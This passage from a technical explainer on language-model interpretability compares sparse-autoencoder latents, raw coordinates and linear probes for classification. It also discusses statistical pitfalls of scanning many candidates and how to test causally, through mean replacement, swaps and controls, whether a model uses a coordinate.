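x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre.

Each of the n rows of W_enc gives one weighted sum of the coordinates, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. The vectors b_pre and b_enc are learned offsets. Each column of W_dec is a direction in the representation space, so, apart from the offset, the reconstruction x̂ is a sum of these directions, each multiplied by the value of its latent.

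Training minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + … + |z_n|)

over a very large number of tokens. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty that pushes most latents to exactly zero, and λ sets its strength. The decoder's columns have a fixed length of one, because otherwise training could evade the penalty by shrinking the latents and stretching the columns. The penalty also shrinks the latents that stay active. Gao and colleagues avoided this with a rule called TopK, which drops the penalty, keeps a fixed number of the largest latents for each token and sets the rest to zero.

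An SAE can have more latents than coordinates. For example, an SAE with no offsets could use the same three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, for its encoder and decoder: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). For x = (2, 0), the weighted sums are 2, −1 and −1. Setting the negative sums to zero gives the latents (2, 0, 0), and the decoder returns (2, 0). But if the first two features are both present with strength 2, x is (1, 1.73). The latents are then (1, 1, 0), and the reconstruction is only half as long as x. The method works best when few features are present at once, and anyone training an SAE assumes that this is true of the model.

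Squared error makes SAEs sensitive to scale. An error of 10% of a coordinate's standard deviation adds a hundred times as much to the loss when the coordinate's variance is 100 as when it is 1. Training therefore favours directions with high variance. Gao and colleagues rescaled every vector to the same length. They think this mainly reduces the influence of the first token, whose vector is more than ten times as long as the others in most layers of GPT-2 small. The rescaling gives tokens equal weight but leaves coordinates unequally weighted.

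### Scanning latents instead of coordinates

To scan an SAE, a researcher passes the stored vectors through the encoder and applies the usual steps to each latent. The scan then tests n learned directions instead of d axes. A latent corresponds to a single coordinate only if nearly all of its encoder weight is on that coordinate, which training does not require.

Gao and colleagues ran such a scan on SAEs for GPT-2 small and GPT-4. Their 61 two-class tasks included the sentiment of product reviews, the topic of news articles, the language of a text and the occupations of people. For each task, they recorded the lowest log loss of any single-latent logistic regression:

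min over i, w, b of the log loss, with p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·aᵢ + b)).

Here aᵢ is the value of latent i *before* ReLU or TopK sets anything to zero. Apart from an offset, aᵢ is a projection of x onto a direction, so this is a coordinate scan on learned axes.

In GPT-2 small, latents did substantially better than coordinates of the residual stream. TopK latents generally did better than ReLU latents, and larger dictionaries tended to do better than smaller ones. In GPT-4, the best coordinates scored 0.600 (lower is better), compared with 0.693 for always guessing a probability of one half. The latents beat the coordinates, and their scores improved during training even though SAE training used no labels.

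The SAEs' advantage over coordinates could come partly from having more candidates. GPT-2 small has 768 coordinates, while one of its SAEs can have tens of thousands of latents or more. A comparison with an equal number of random directions would have tested this. But the number of candidates can't explain the improvement during training, because an SAE's size stays the same. Gao and colleagues call the metric "quite noisy" and note that it relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural.

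Some latents respond to position in the text. Gao and colleagues found that the two densest latents were always the same across various SAEs for GPT-2 small. One was active on about 40% of tokens, more strongly later in the text, and the other was active on about 35%, more strongly earlier. On the last token of a text, either could act as a measure of length.

Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that seems to have done this. It had an AUC of 1.000 on distinguishing short scenarios from long ones, and between 0.988 and 0.991 on three tasks that each concerned a different category of news. No single number could separate each of three categories this well from the same pool of other articles, because only two categories can be at the ends of its range. The negative examples in these tasks therefore probably differed from the positive ones in more than topic. Kantamneni and colleagues list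 it as a spurious latent that classifies by length.

### Do latents make better classifiers?

If latents correspond to the concepts that a model uses, a probe on a few of them should need less data than a probe on the whole vector and be less affected by errors in that data. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 two-class datasets, mainly with Gemma-2-9B and public SAEs of about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million latents. Their SAE probes used the 16 or 128 latents whose mean activations differed most between the two classes. They compared these probes with five kinds of classifier on the full vector, including logistic regression and small neural networks.

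To avoid selection bias, they imagined a researcher who picks the method with the best validation score, and asked whether adding SAE probes to the options improved the test score of the chosen method. With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, the researcher would have chosen an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding SAE probes would have slightly lowered average performance.

SAE probes also did not help in conditions chosen to favour them. Kantamneni and colleagues reduced the training data to as few as 2 examples, made the classes unequal in size and flipped up to half of the training labels, but the latents gave no meaningful average improvement in any of these tests. On eight datasets with altered test examples, such as translations, SAE probes often lost more accuracy than logistic regression on the full vector. The main results, apart from those on altered examples, also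 held in Llama-3.1-8B.

An earlier study had reported a small advantage for SAE probes that used each latent's maximum over all tokens. When Kantamneni and colleagues also used this maximum, the share of datasets on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It then fell to 8.7% when they added a baseline that learns which tokens to weight most. These percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46, so they probably reflect a few wins among 46 datasets. In a post about the project, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they say that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once they found a strong baseline.

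In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar experience when trying to detect harmful intent in user prompts that differed from the training prompts. SAEs did worse than linear probes, and partly for this reason the team gave fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority.

*SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, includes a sparse-probing test. According to *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), this test trains probes on small numbers of latents, using five datasets, and higher accuracy counts as evidence that concepts line up with only a few latents. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used the test to compare ordinary SAEs with versions that kept some parts at or near their random starting values. The ordinary SAEs scored 0.72 and the partly random ones 0.69.

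This shows that a good score is weak evidence that an SAE has learned meaningful directions, but the partly random SAEs had also learned a lot. One version froze the decoder's directions but trained the encoder, whose output is all that a scan reads. Another let each decoder direction move up to 37 degrees from its starting point. With 73,728 random starting directions in 2,304 dimensions, the closest one to any given feature would start about 85 degrees away, so training could bring it within about 48 degrees, much closer than chance. The third version is the most relevant control for a scan because it froze the encoder's directions and trained only the thresholds and the decoder.

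### What latents are good for

The negative results concern classification with labels. The usual reply is the advice in the title of a 2025 paper by Peng, Movva and colleagues, "Use sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known concepts" (cited in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, 2026). A researcher with labels already knows what to look for, and a linear probe will usually find it. An SAE needs no labels to produce a list of candidate concepts, and public tools already describe many latents.

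Kantamneni and colleagues made such discoveries themselves. In a dataset of human and AI-generated texts, the latent that separated the classes with an AUC of 0.82 was above zero mainly on punctuation, which led them to notice that the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. They could also have found the problem without an SAE, because an ordinary probe they ran on 2.8 million tokens of other text also responded most strongly to punctuation.

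A second case is more favourable to latents. In a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, one latent often disagreed with the labels, and many of these labels were wrong. A majority vote of three language models judged 25% of a sample of labels to be mistaken. On the mislabelled sentences, the latent agreed with the vote more often than an ordinary probe did, which may be partly because a single latent has little flexibility to fit wrong labels. But the two agreed with the vote about equally often overall, so the latent must have done worse on correctly labelled sentences.

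Latents have also done well at tasks other than classification. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) uses them to match mathematical statements written in different formal languages, such as Lean 4 and HOL Light. Unweighted latents did worse than the original vectors in 15 of 18 comparisons. Giving rarely active latents more weight reversed this result, and in two tasks the weighted latents beat every baseline at all layers and dictionary sizes tested. A random dictionary of the same size, sparsity and weighting did worse than the original vectors on every task, which is good evidence that the learned directions matter.

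*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) shows a strength and a weakness of SAEs in the same model. The SAE had separate latents for two kinds of detector activity that principal component analysis mixed into one direction. But no single latent passed the study's tests for errors in the reconstructed angle, even though a linear probe could predict those errors with an AUC of 0.925. A scan of the latents would therefore have missed information that the probe could use.

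Differences in method account for some of the disagreement. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, notes that studies with positive and negative results used different tokens, classifiers and baselines, so they need not contradict each other. It adds that the difference should not be attributed entirely to whether a study combined several tokens. Even so, the evidence so far gives little reason to prefer latents to a linear probe when labels are available and accuracy is the goal.

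### Splitting and absorption

A concept may also be spread over several latents, which is called feature splitting. Suppose a small SAE has one latent for sports news, while a larger one has separate latents for football, tennis, athletics and swimming. If half of the articles are about sport, divided equally among the four, the single latent can classify all of them correctly. Each specialised latent can identify only its own quarter of the sports articles, so a threshold on it is at most 62.5% accurate. The scan would therefore show four modest peaks for the larger SAE and one perfect peak for the smaller, although both contain the same information.

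Feature absorption is harder to notice. *A is for Absorption* (2024) studied it with latents that respond to a word's first letter. A latent might fire on nearly every word that begins with S but not on "snake", because a more specific latent for "snake" supplies the S direction. Training encourages this because one active latent is sparser than two. The general latent's description doesn't reveal these gaps, so a researcher who scans a dataset dominated by the word "snake" could wrongly conclude that the model does not represent the first letter.

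Sparse probes can help detect both feature splitting and absorption. If accuracy rises sharply when a probe can use two latents instead of one, the concept is probably split. If the main latents don't activate on words that a full linear probe classifies correctly, another latent may have absorbed the feature. Absorption was more common in wider and sparser SAEs, so enlarging the dictionary to find more concepts can make latents less complete detectors of their concepts.

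Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 when they translated the sentences into French. It did not fire at all on the French phrase, and of the 16 languages they tried, it was most active in English. Something like splitting may explain this, with other latents representing the French phrase. However, Gao and colleagues found latents in GPT-4 that responded to the same concept in several languages.

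An SAE may also have no latent for a concept. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial data from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with some features much more common than others. Three of the four kinds of SAE they trained recovered only 7–9% of the features, and TopK, the best, recovered 43%. The SAEs found almost only the most common features. So if a scan finds no latent for a rare concept, that is weak evidence that the language model doesn't represent it.

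### Different seeds, different latents

Pretraining a language model twice gives two different sets of coordinates. Training an SAE twice on the same language model also gives different sets of features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random seed. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on a feed-forward layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. ReLU SAEs were more consistent than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity.

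The 30% is an average over all features, so it does not give the chance that the best latent for a task will recur. A latent that captures a common and distinct concept may be much more stable than most. A researcher could test this by repeating the scan on several SAEs and matching the best latents by their directions or activations, as one would match neurons across separately trained models.

Good classification does not seem to require an SAE whose features vary across seeds. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) introduces a method designed to learn more consistent features. On the 113 datasets from Kantamneni and colleagues, the method scored close to the best SAEs when a probe could use only one or five latents.

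*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) offers a good template for testing latents. The study used five seeds for each type of SAE and probes on 1, 20 and 100 latents, which it reselected in each round of cross-validation. Its controls included 20 randomly chosen active latents and the first principal component, which help show whether the selected latents add anything beyond a random selection or one high-variance direction.

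### More latents, more lucky winners

The best score expected by chance rises with the size of the dictionary. With 277 test sentences and equally common classes, the calculation for the luckiest coordinate gives an expected best score of about 59.5% among 768 useless coordinates. For 65,536 useless, independent latents that are above their cut-offs on about half of the sentences, the expected maximum is 4.30 standard deviations above 50%, or about 63%. It rises to about 65% for a million latents and 66% for 16 million.

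These small increases make it much harder to find a weakly informative latent. If one latent has a true accuracy of 60% and all the others are uninformative, it would rank first in about 56% of scans with 768 candidates, but in only about 17% with 65,536. To pass a Bonferroni correction, one of 65,536 latents would need an accuracy of about 64.4%, compared with 61.5% for one of 768 coordinates.

Most latents fire on far fewer than half of the sentences, which lowers the chance maximum. If a latent fires on three of the 277 sentences, a rule that predicts class 1 when it fires and class 0 otherwise can be at most about 51% accurate, because the rule makes the same prediction for the other 274. If a latent is unrelated to the class and fires on a share f of n sentences, the rule's accuracy has a standard deviation of about √(f(1 − f)/n).

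| Share of sentences on which each latent fires | Standard deviation of one score | Expected best of 65,536 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.0 points | 62.9% |
| 10% | 1.8 points | 57.8% |
| 1% | 0.6 points | 52.9% |

Real SAEs can be even sparser. Kantamneni and colleagues used one with about 131,000 latents, of which about 114 were active per token. If a researcher reads only the last token of each of 277 test sentences, a latent fires 0.24 times in total on average, so most latents never fire. Taking the maximum over all tokens makes latents fire on many more sentences and brings the chance maximum closer to 63%. Rare firing also doesn't affect the scan by Gao and colleagues, because they used the latents' values before most were set to zero.

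Even when latents rarely fire, a researcher who looks at precision instead of accuracy can make false discoveries. Among 65,536 useless latents that each fire on 1% of sentences, about 450 would fire on at least five of the 277 sentences and only in one class, so they would look like perfectly specific detectors. Conversely, a useful latent that fires on 3% of positive reviews and no negative ones would be only 51.5% accurate, so a scan by accuracy would rank it below many useless latents that fire more often. Reporting precision and recall on new sentences, along with how many times the latent fired, reveals both problems.

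Selecting a latent by its score can also make it seem to generalise worse than it does. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) picks the latent with the highest AUC on familiar data, then reports its AUC on both familiar and unfamiliar data. Part of any drop between the two may therefore come from selection bias in the familiar score. Scoring the chosen latent on a separate set of familiar data would remove that bias.

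### Choosing between the three methods

Training an SAE takes far more compute than any other step in these methods. Korznikov and colleagues trained each of their SAEs for about 12 hours on one A100 GPU, and Gao and colleagues trained their largest on 40 billion tokens. Some models have public SAEs, which make this training unnecessary. It makes sense to first run a linear probe to check whether the representation contains the information, and then scan coordinates or latents to see whether a single direction carries most of it.

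| | Raw coordinates | Linear probe | SAE latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost, once the vectors are stored | Seconds to minutes | Seconds to minutes | Hours or more to train an SAE; much less with a public one |
| Supervision | Labels to fit cut-offs and choose a coordinate | Labels to fit all the weights | None to train the SAE; labels to choose a latent |
| Sensitivity to scale | None with exact cut-offs | Through a penalty or early stopping | Through the reconstruction loss, and through ranking by raw mean difference |
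| Number of candidates | d, often 768 to several thousand | One classifier with d weights | n, from about 16,000 to 16 million in the SAEs discussed here |
| What a peak means | One axis predicts the label | There is no peak; a high score means that some weighted sum predicts the label | One learned direction predicts the label, but an SAE with another seed may lack it |

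## Testing whether the model uses the coordinate

A coordinate, a latent or a weighted sum can carry information that the model does not use in its answer. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, showed three vision-language models pictures of simple objects and asked whether a particular object, such as a blue sphere, was present. Linear probes on their hidden states predicted the colours and materials of the other objects almost perfectly, although the one-word answer did not depend on these properties.

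A high score in a scan is therefore weak support for the claim by Rudman and colleagues that a single outlier dimension drives the model's decisions. They did not intervene on that dimension, and they compared their thresholds with the true labels instead of the model's answers. Comparing them with the model's answers is a simple check that needs no intervention. On sentences that the model gets wrong, a coordinate that drives the answer should usually predict the model's wrong answer. If it predicts the true label instead, the coordinate is not driving the answer.

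*Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) similarly compares a linear probe with the model's own yes-or-no answer on the same hidden state. It concludes that models can encode which of two events causes the other even when their answers fail to express it. Agreement between a coordinate and the answer also doesn't prove that the model uses the coordinate, since both could depend on something else in the representation.

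### Reading the weights of a linear head

The easiest case is a fine-tuned model whose linear classification head reads the scanned vector directly. Let vᵢ be the head's weight on coordinate i for class 1 minus its weight for class 0, and μᵢ the coordinate's mean over all sentences. The class score, which decides between the two classes, is then

score = average score + Σ vᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ).

Each term in the sum is one coordinate's contribution, and the calculation is exact. Suppose that a representation has two coordinates, both with mean zero, and that the average score is also zero:

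| | Coordinate 1 | Coordinate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Class means | −1 and +1 | −1 and +1 |
| Standard deviation within each class | 0.5 | 1 |
| Accuracy of the best threshold | 97.7% | 84.1% |
| Weight vᵢ | 0.01 | 1.5 |
| Average difference in contribution between the classes | 0.02 | 3 |

A scan would rank coordinate 1 first, but coordinate 2 determines almost every prediction. For a sentence with the values 1.2 and −0.4, the contributions are 0.012 and −0.6, so the model predicts class 0 although coordinate 1 clearly indicates class 1. If the noise in the two coordinates is independent, replacing coordinate 1 with its mean would change only about one prediction in 600. A real head might give little weight to such a good predictor because other coordinates already carry the same information, or because fine-tuning stopped early.

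The last row of the table is vᵢ times the gap between the class means. Dividing it by the sum over all coordinates gives the coordinate's share of the separation in the class score. Coordinate 1's share is 0.7%. The largest outlier in fine-tuned GPT-2 varies so much that even a small weight could give it a large share. The claim by Rudman and colleagues is therefore plausible for GPT-2, but they do not report the weights.

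The calculation does not work for an earlier layer, because later layers transform the vector before it reaches the head. It also fails if a normalisation step comes between the vector and the head, since changing one coordinate then rescales all the others, or if the head is nonlinear. BERT's usual head, for example, multiplies the vector by a matrix and applies a nonlinear function before the final weights. In these cases, a researcher can replace vᵢ with the slope of the class score with respect to xᵢ, but this is reliable only for small changes, and larger ones require an experiment.

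### Four interventions

To intervene, a researcher runs the model up to the scanned layer, edits the coordinate, runs the remaining layers and compares the output with the original. If the scan averaged the coordinate over tokens, the researcher usually has to edit its value at each token, because most models don't compute that average.

The mildest edit replaces the coordinate with its mean, which removes all differences between sentences in that coordinate. The researcher can also swap in the value from a sentence of the opposite class. This needs to be compared with swaps between sentences of the same class, which show how often the answer changes merely because the value does. Another edit adds the gap between the class means to shift a sentence towards the other class. The researcher can also delete the coordinate from the stored vectors and retrain a full linear probe, without running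 the model again.

| Intervention | If it has a clear effect | If it has little effect |
|---|---|---|
| Replace with the mean | The model needs the coordinate's variation, for this task or another | The model ignores the variation, or other coordinates make up for it |
| Swap with the opposite class | If answers move towards the other class more than after same-class swaps, the value influences the decision | This value alone does not decide the answer |
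| Shift towards the other class mean | The coordinate can steer the answer, at least at the size of shift tested | The model ignores the shift, or other coordinates outweigh it |
| Delete it and retrain the probe | The coordinate held information that a linear probe cannot recover from the rest | The same information is available elsewhere |

The last test measures how concentrated the information is in the coordinate, not whether the model uses it, but it helps interpret the other tests. Suppose mean replacement leaves the model's answers unchanged. If the retrained probe is as accurate as before, the model may be using the same information from other coordinates. If the probe's accuracy falls sharply, that explanation is less likely, and the model probably makes little use of what the coordinate encodes.

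Mean replacement also has a weakness when fine-tuning has split the coordinate's values into two clumps. If one class lies near −5 and the other near +5, the mean is close to zero, a value that almost no real sentence has. Swapping avoids this problem for the coordinate itself, although the edited vector as a whole may still be unlike any the model normally produces.

### Why zeroing misleads

Many researchers set a coordinate to zero instead. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a model. Zeroing removes the coordinate's average value along with its variation across sentences, and only the variation can carry information about the label.

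Sun and colleagues separated the two changes in LLaMA2-7B by editing massive activations, which are huge, nearly constant values that occur at a few tokens. They edited four of these values in the layer where they first appear. Setting them to zero cut the model's average accuracy on five benchmarks from 68.95% to 36.75%, while setting them to their means left it at 68.94%. Accuracy on these benchmarks evidently depends on the values being large, but not on their varying between inputs.

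Owen and colleagues repeated the comparison in other models. In Mistral 7B, zeroing the massive activations raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 4.99 to about 26 million, while replacing them with their means left it at 4.99. These activations almost certainly include the coordinate that best detected ambiguous questions. Zeroing it would make the model fail on everything, not just ambiguous questions. The damage was much smaller in Gemma-2-9B, where zeroing raised perplexity only from 6.38 to 7.09, and Owen and colleagues found no clear way to predict which models would be fragile.

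Normalisation is one reason zeroing can do such wide damage. Suppose a vector has 767 entries with a mean of zero and a variance of 1, plus one entry of 100. LayerNorm divides by the standard deviation of all 768 entries, which is about 3.7. Setting the large entry to zero reduces this to about 1, so every other entry comes out about 3.7 times larger than the values the later layers were trained on.

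The best-known ablations of outlier dimensions have the same ambiguity. Kovaleva and colleagues set BERT's two outlier coordinates to zero, and performance on SST-2 dropped sharply. This could be because the model lost information about sentiment, a constant that later layers need, or both. Replacing the coordinates with their means would have helped to distinguish these explanations, but Kovaleva and colleagues did not try it.

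Their results also show why testing one coordinate at a time can understate its importance. Disabling coordinate 308 alone lowered the SST-2 score by 0.6 points, and disabling 381 alone lowered it by 3.4. Disabling both lowered it by about five times the sum of these two losses. Each coordinate may partly compensate for the other's absence, so a researcher who finds several peaks should also edit them together.

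How the mean is computed also matters. A model's values at the first token can differ enormously from those at later tokens, so Owen and colleagues used separate means for the two. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) describes a problem with computing a separate mean at each token position. If only one prompt is long enough to reach a position, the mean there is that prompt's own value, and the replacement removes nothing.

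### Good predictors and influential neurons

Antverg and Belinkov's second pitfall of studying individual neurons is confusing the information a model encodes with the information it uses. In multilingual BERT, they edited the top-ranked coordinates for a grammatical attribute and looked at the word the model then predicted. They wanted the same word with a different value of the attribute, as when an edit for tense turns "makes" into "made".

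For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting 50 coordinates towards the other gender produced the intended change in 37% of cases and errors of any kind in 49%. Setting the same 50 to zero produced the intended change in 0% of cases and errors in 1%. A researcher who had tried only zeroing would have concluded that the model did not use these coordinates. Zeroing about 400 of the layer's 768 coordinates usually left the output unchanged, presumably because the remaining ones carried enough of the same information.

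The experiment shows that these coordinates *can* control gender, but it is weaker evidence that their ordinary values do so, because the shifts were large. Antverg and Belinkov moved the top-ranked coordinate by eight times the gap between the class means, and lower-ranked coordinates by smaller multiples. If the class means lie two standard deviations apart, the top coordinate moves by 16 standard deviations, far outside its normal range. They chose eight because smaller multiples produced fewer intended changes and larger ones caused more unintended damage.

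The Gaussian ranking gave probes the best small sets of coordinates, but Probeless, which had usually done worse in probing, worked better for intervening. For Spanish number in the last layer, the Gaussian ranking produced the intended change in only 16% of cases with 140 coordinates, while Probeless reached 40% with 80. Part of this advantage may come from scale. Moving every coordinate by the same number of within-class standard deviations would make the comparison fairer, though the changes could still differ in absolute size.

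Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured whether interventions do what researchers intend. They used sentences such as "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door", where BERT must choose between "lock" and "locks". An intervention on the subject's number should completely change the encoding of "boy" (completeness) and leave the encoding of "keys" alone (selectivity). Separate probes, trained on other data, estimated both properties from 0 to 1.

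In the last layer, a method that moves the vector to the other side of a set of linear classifiers had a completeness of 1.00 and a selectivity of 0.72. A method that uses the same kind of classifiers to remove the information had a completeness of 0.33 and a selectivity of 0.78. Canby and colleagues suggest that removal does badly because it has no natural counterpart. "Boy" can become "boys", but no English subject is neither singular nor plural. Their probes were not trained on vectors with the information removed, so the low completeness may partly reflect how the probes behave on unfamiliar input. These methods edit whole directions, but the argument about natural counterparts is also a reason to prefer swaps and shifts to removal for single coordinates.

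### Controls for an intervention

Changing a coordinate can affect the output for reasons unrelated to the label, so three comparisons are particularly useful:

- Apply the same edit to random coordinates of equal variance. Sun and colleagues compared massive activations with values of median size, and Kovaleva and colleagues compared outliers with random pairs, but neither control matches the size of the original values. Kovaleva and colleagues came closer when they disabled an equal number of BERT's largest LayerNorm biases, together with the matching scales. This raised the language-modelling loss from 2.30 to 3.42, compared with 4.53 for the outliers and 2.32 for random choices.
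- Make changes of equal size in other coordinates. Adding 20 to one coordinate and 0.2 to another says little about which matters more. This control is missing from the steering experiments on ambiguous questions.
- Measure unrelated tasks. If replacing a "sentiment" coordinate with its mean harms grammar and arithmetic as much as sentiment, the coordinate has a more general role.

A researcher should also compare the edit with a swap of the whole vector. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how a swap along a single direction can create an effect that the model never normally produces. Suppose x₁ is −1 for one class and +1 for the other, but nothing later in the model uses it. x₂ is always 0, but the model's answer would change if it were 1. The projection on the direction (0.71, 0.71) predicts the label perfectly because it includes x₁. Replacing the projection of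 (−1, 0) with that of (1, 0) gives (0, 1), which changes the answer. Replacing the whole vector gives (1, 0), and the answer stays the same.

A raw coordinate can have the same problem, since its axis could also lie between an unread direction and a dormant one. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) finds that swapping along a direction trained to maximise the intervention's effect can have a larger effect than swapping the whole vector, which is a warning sign. Limiting the size of the edit does not solve the problem, because a swap along one direction never moves the vector further than a full swap does. Researchers disagree about how serious this is, and the paper cites a reply by Wu and colleagues arguing that such effects can still be meaningful.

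### Recent causal checks of probes

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, applied several of these ideas to a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B. They asked the model to judge factual statements but told it to answer incorrectly. They ranked the latents of a sparse autoencoder by how closely each aligned with the probe's direction, and separately by how strongly a small change in each would affect the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only 12 latents were in the top 100 of both rankings, although chance would give fewer than one.

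Removing latents that ranked high on both lists changed 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing latents that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the edits had not simply broken it. In a sample of 800 statements, 86 of the 90 changed answers went from "True" to "False", so the edit pushed the model towards "False" rather than making it more truthful.

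The headline results overstate the difference between the shared and probe-only latents. When Tiwari and colleagues chose the latents on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, removing the shared latents changed 12.2% of answers and removing the probe-only latents changed 8.5%. The random control is also weak, because they matched the sets by number of latents and not by the size of the change that removal makes. Most latents are zero on any given token, so removing them there has no effect.

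One-dimensional probes give mixed results as well. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) compared two models that process both images and text. In Chameleon-7B, a probe on one direction was perfectly accurate, and intervening along that direction worked. In BAGEL, the one-dimensional probe was 72.9% accurate, well above chance, but intervening along that direction or a larger set of directions did not produce the selective effect the study was looking for. Probes on the full vector were almost perfect at every layer of both models, so they could not have revealed this difference. The study suggests using one-dimensional probes, which need little compute, to decide which layers to intervene in first.
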